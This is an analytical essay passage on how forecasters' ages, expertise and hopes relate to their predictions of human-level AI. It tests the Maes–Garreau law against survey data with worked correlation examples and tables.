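Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also found that people disagreed more within groups than between them. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, would best describe AI in 2030. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% and the general public 18.1%. However, only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, so the answers may not represent their professions well.

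The differences may be small partly because expertise in AI is not the same as expertise in forecasting it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% of the AI researchers said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Researchers' backgrounds also seemed to affect their forecasts. In all three surveys the team ran between 2016 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

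The general public differs more clearly from the experts. In *Introducing LEAP*, the public predicted less progress than the expert panel in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, whom the institute had not chosen for their knowledge of AI.

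## Do people predict AI for the end of their own lives?

According to the Maes–Garreau law, predictors' ages should also affect the dates they give, because people hope technology will save them from death and so expect it to arrive just in time. The available tests suggest that predictors of human-level AI mostly don't do this, although one of the best-known tests is weaker than it looks.

### Where the law came from

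In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to avoid death by copying their minds into computers, now usually called mind uploading. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks, who later described the talk in a book, wrote that "the years matched up for each of them". Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

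The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope and thought it applied more widely. He suggested that once a technology seems achievable, people tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned these observations into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his website The Technium. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its maker is still alive. According to his law, most favourable predictions about future technology will fall on or before that date.

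Kelly and a researcher also charted all the predictions they could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. In half the cases, the predictor would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak support for the Maes–Garreau law, since half is not "most" and few people live to 100.

Kelly's law is also much weaker than the pattern Maes described. In Maes's strict version, predicted dates cluster at the end of the predictor's expected life, while Kelly's weak version requires only that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. A 30-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits the weak version, but that date is about forty years too early for the strict one.

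Kelly was struck by how many forecasts pointed to 2040, by which time he expected most baby boomers to be dead. But he also listed 2040 as the year when a desktop computer was supposed to match the power of a human brain. People who base their forecasts on that trend in computing power will arrive at about the same year whatever their age, and any year falls near the end of some generation's lives. One has to compare predictors of different ages to tell whether their forecasts follow this trend or their own life expectancies.

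### How many dates fall near the predictor's death?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict version in 2012. They found 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, and calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death. Only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected year of death, so they rejected the law.

Sotala had published a smaller version of the calculation in a comment on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed that everyone would live to 80, treated anyone already older as dying at their current age, and kept only the earliest prediction by each person. This left 37 people. (The 55 in the paper probably include several predictions by the same people.)

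| When the predictor expected AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| More than 30 years before death | 3 |
| 11 to 30 years before | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years before | 6 |
| Within 5 years of death | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years after | 2 |
| 11 to 30 years after | 5 |
| More than 30 years after | 9 |

The individual gaps run from 41 years before death to 184 years after it. Six (16%) are within five years of death and 14 (38%) within ten. The median is two years after death, which seems to fit the strict version of the law but could be a coincidence. For example, a 50-year-old who expects AI in 30 years, the median wait in AI Impacts' cleaned dataset, is predicting it for the year they turn 80, whether or not they have thought about how old they will be. The spread is more informative. The middle half of the gaps runs from 10 years before death to 30 years after.

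To know whether 16% is a lot, we need to know what share would fall near death if age made no difference. One reader of Armstrong's post asked what would happen if the ages and the predictions were paired at random, and got the reply that the real data looked roughly like that. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that five people are aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and that five predictions give waits of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years. There are 25 ways to pair a person with a prediction:

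| Predicted date | All 25 random pairings | Sotala's 37 people |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years of death | 16% | 16% |
| Within 10 years of death | 40% | 38% |
| No later than the year of death | 52% | 49% |

The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the waits chosen. With waits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, the random shares would be 20%, 52% and 60%. A proper test would shuffle the real ages and dates many times. Still, the example shows that a modest cluster around the year of death needs no special explanation.

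Two other patterns in the data suggest that people ignored their ages. Armstrong saw a very weak tendency for fifty-year-olds to predict AI just within their lifetimes, and Sotala noticed that younger people were more likely to expect to see it. Both patterns would appear if everyone expected to wait 30 years, because AI would then arrive when today's 30-year-olds were 60, today's 50-year-olds were 80 and today's 70-year-olds were 100. Under the strict version of the Maes–Garreau law, all three groups would expect AI when they were about 80, so the young would be no more likely than the old to expect to see it.

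The assumed lifespan matters too. Maes used 70 years, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. Shifting Sotala's gaps gives approximate results for other lifespans:

| Assumed lifespan | Within 5 years of death | No later than the year of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8 of 37 (22%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| 80 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| 90 | 3 of 37 (8%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| 100 | 3 of 37 (8%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |

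The strict version of the law fails at every lifespan, but whether the weak version holds depends on how long one thinks the predictors will live, or how long they themselves expect to live. People who hope for large advances in medicine may well expect to reach 100.

The sample of 37 people also slightly favours the weak version. Sotala had earlier counted 46 people, including some whose ages he did not know but who predicted AI so far in the future that they would obviously be dead by then. Only 19 of the 46 (41%) expected AI within their lifetimes. Neither count quite tests Kelly's law, which concerns *favourable* predictions, because some of these people may have dreaded human-level AI.

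### Does age predict time to AI?

In AI Impacts' cleaned dataset, the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted time to AI was −0.017, which is almost zero. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, or is very weak, or is hidden by some other effect. For example, if young people tended to expect AI sooner because they were more optimistic about technology, that could cancel out a tendency among older people to predict earlier dates.

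The strict version makes a clear prediction here. If everybody expects AI at the end of their life, then

time to AI = lifespan − age.

With the same lifespan for everyone, each extra year of age takes one year off the wait, so the correlation is −1. The weak version requires only that time to AI be no *more* than lifespan minus age, and this allows many different correlations. Suppose that the predictors' average age is 45, with a standard deviation of 15 years:

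| How people choose their dates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone names the year they turn 80 | −1 |
| Everyone picks a random year between now and turning 80 | About −0.56 |
| Everyone picks a random wait of 10 to 30 years, whatever their age | 0 |

In the last case, everyone under 50 expects AI within their lifetime, so the weak version holds for most people even though age has no effect. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence against the strict version but little evidence for or against the weak one.

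The sample is also small. AI Impacts does not report how many of the 65 predictors had known ages. If all of them did, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.26 to 0.23. If only 40 did, it would run from −0.33 to 0.30. Both intervals exclude a correlation close to −1 but allow a mild tendency for older people to expect AI sooner.

A noisy version of the strict law would not produce a correlation close to −1 either. Sotala's 37 gaps have a standard deviation of about 45 years. If people predicted AI for the end of their lives but missed by that much, the correlation would be only about −0.32 (−15/√(15² + 45²), again taking 15 years as the standard deviation of age). The interval for 65 people barely excludes this value, and the interval for 40 people includes it. A better argument against the strict law is that dates this spread out can hardly be called a cluster.

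Extreme dates cause a further problem. Imagine four people who follow the strict law perfectly, plus a fifth who expects AI in a thousand years:

| Age | Time to AI (years) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 |

Including the fifth person changes the correlation from −1 to −0.03, which is about what AI Impacts found. If that person were 70 instead of 45, the correlation would be +0.69. A rank correlation, which treats 1,000 years only as the longest wait, would be −0.7 for the original table, so the pattern would still be visible.

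It is unclear whether this happened in AI Impacts' calculation. The cleaned dataset does contain such dates, but AI Impacts did not say whether they affected the correlation, and did not report a rank correlation. The person who predicted AI in 3012 would distort the figure only if the spreadsheet included their age. That person is not among Sotala's 37, where the largest gap is 184 years, but AI Impacts may have had different ages. Anyone with the spreadsheet could settle this by calculating the rank correlation.

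### Later tests

Large surveys of researchers have since looked for similar effects, using time in the field as a rough substitute for age and methods that extreme answers don't easily distort. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, analysed a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. They used the logarithm of each person's expected wait, which reduces the influence of very long waits, and a form of regression that gives outliers less weight. More senior researchers expected slightly longer waits, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). In the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of time in the field.

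These results are more reliable than the correlation of −0.017, but they are limited because most of the researchers were early in their careers. Respondents in 2016 had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years earlier, and the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI. If nearly everyone is far from death, the surveys contain little variation in remaining lifespan.

Asking the same people twice avoids some of these problems. A person's expected year of death hardly changes in three years, so under the strict version their predicted date for AI should hardly change either. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared answers that 49 researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. The group's date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change was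 not statistically significant. I. J. Good's sixteen-year change of date also counts against the strict version.

The general public might be a better place to look, because its ages vary more. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, used rank correlations and did find that older people expected some developments sooner. But they were not the developments that an older person would hope for:

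| Development | Rank correlation between age and expected time |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | −0.19 |
| Major increase in unemployment | −0.13 |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Major medical breakthroughs | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Major improvement in standard of living | −0.04 (not significant) |

The strongest correlation with age in this table is for uncontrollable superintelligence, which could kill people. If older people were predicting their own rescue, medical breakthroughs should be near the top. One possible explanation is that older respondents rated their own knowledge of AI lower, and people with less knowledge tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner. Since 66% of respondents thought it would never happen, the correlation may also mostly reflect who was willing to rule it out.

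### Is this evidence against wishful thinking?

AI Impacts also concluded that the law might still hold for technologies that could directly save people from death, such as uploading or the singularity. A machine that only matches a human would not do this. That difference would explain how Maes could have found a strong pattern where AI Impacts found none.

The explanation is reasonable, but the distinction may not have been so clear to the predictors. According to Kelly, Maes's colleagues all agreed that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately. Someone who expects human-level AI to become superhuman soon afterwards has almost as much reason to hope for human-level AI as for superhuman AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Participants in AGI conferences gave a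 median 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines, but only 15% within two years. A hopeful person who expected a gap of 20 years would need human-level AI to arrive 20 years before their death. A test that looks for predicted dates near death would miss this person, but the correlation test would not, because subtracting 20 years from everyone's wait leaves the correlation unchanged.

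AI Impacts also concluded that the law's failure is evidence against wishful thinking strongly influencing AI predictions. This fits poorly with its first conclusion. If human-level AI is not a technology people count on to save them, they have no reason to wish for it before they die, and the lack of a link between age and predictions is little evidence of how much their wishes affect their forecasts.

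People can also have wishes unrelated to their lifespans. A researcher may want their project to succeed, to get funding, or to work on something that matters. If such hopes led everyone to halve their estimates, all the predictions would be badly biased, but the correlation with age could still be zero. Armstrong and Sotala's other explanation for poor forecasts is a self-serving bias of this kind. They suggest that predicting AI in 15 to 25 years earns a forecaster credit now, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

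A positive result would not have proved wishful thinking either. Kelly himself suggested a more innocent explanation for the law, that people place their predictions before their own deaths because they find it hard to imagine the world afterward. The weak version of the law also becomes true almost automatically as people expect AI sooner, because nearly everyone who now expects AI to overtake top experts within a few years also expects to be alive then.

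AI Impacts suggested a more direct test, which is to check whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough comparison between groups. It asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely the long-run effects were to be good or bad:

| Group | Median year for a 50% chance | Good or extremely good | Bad or extremely bad |
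|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 2040 | 53% | 36% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 41% | 35% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 61% | 19% |
| Highly cited AI researchers | 2050 | 60% | 21% |

The two most hopeful groups gave the latest dates, which is the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce. The AGI participants gave the earliest date and also the highest chance of an existential catastrophe (24%). The highly cited researchers were older than the average academic, so their late date doesn't fit the Maes–Garreau law well either. But these are only four groups, and they differ in many ways besides how hopeful they are.

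The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues provides weak, mixed evidence in the other direction. Researchers educated in Asia, whose forecasts were 11 years earlier than everyone else's, gave a median 15% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those educated in North America. But when asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, they gave a median chance of 10%, compared with 5% among those educated in North America.

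Comparing individuals would be far more informative than comparing groups. The number of responses to each question implies that at least 1,640 people in the 2023 survey both forecast when machines would outperform humans and estimated how good or bad the result would be. If the more hopeful people expected AI sooner, wishful thinking could explain it, but so could a belief that AI is easy both to build and to control.
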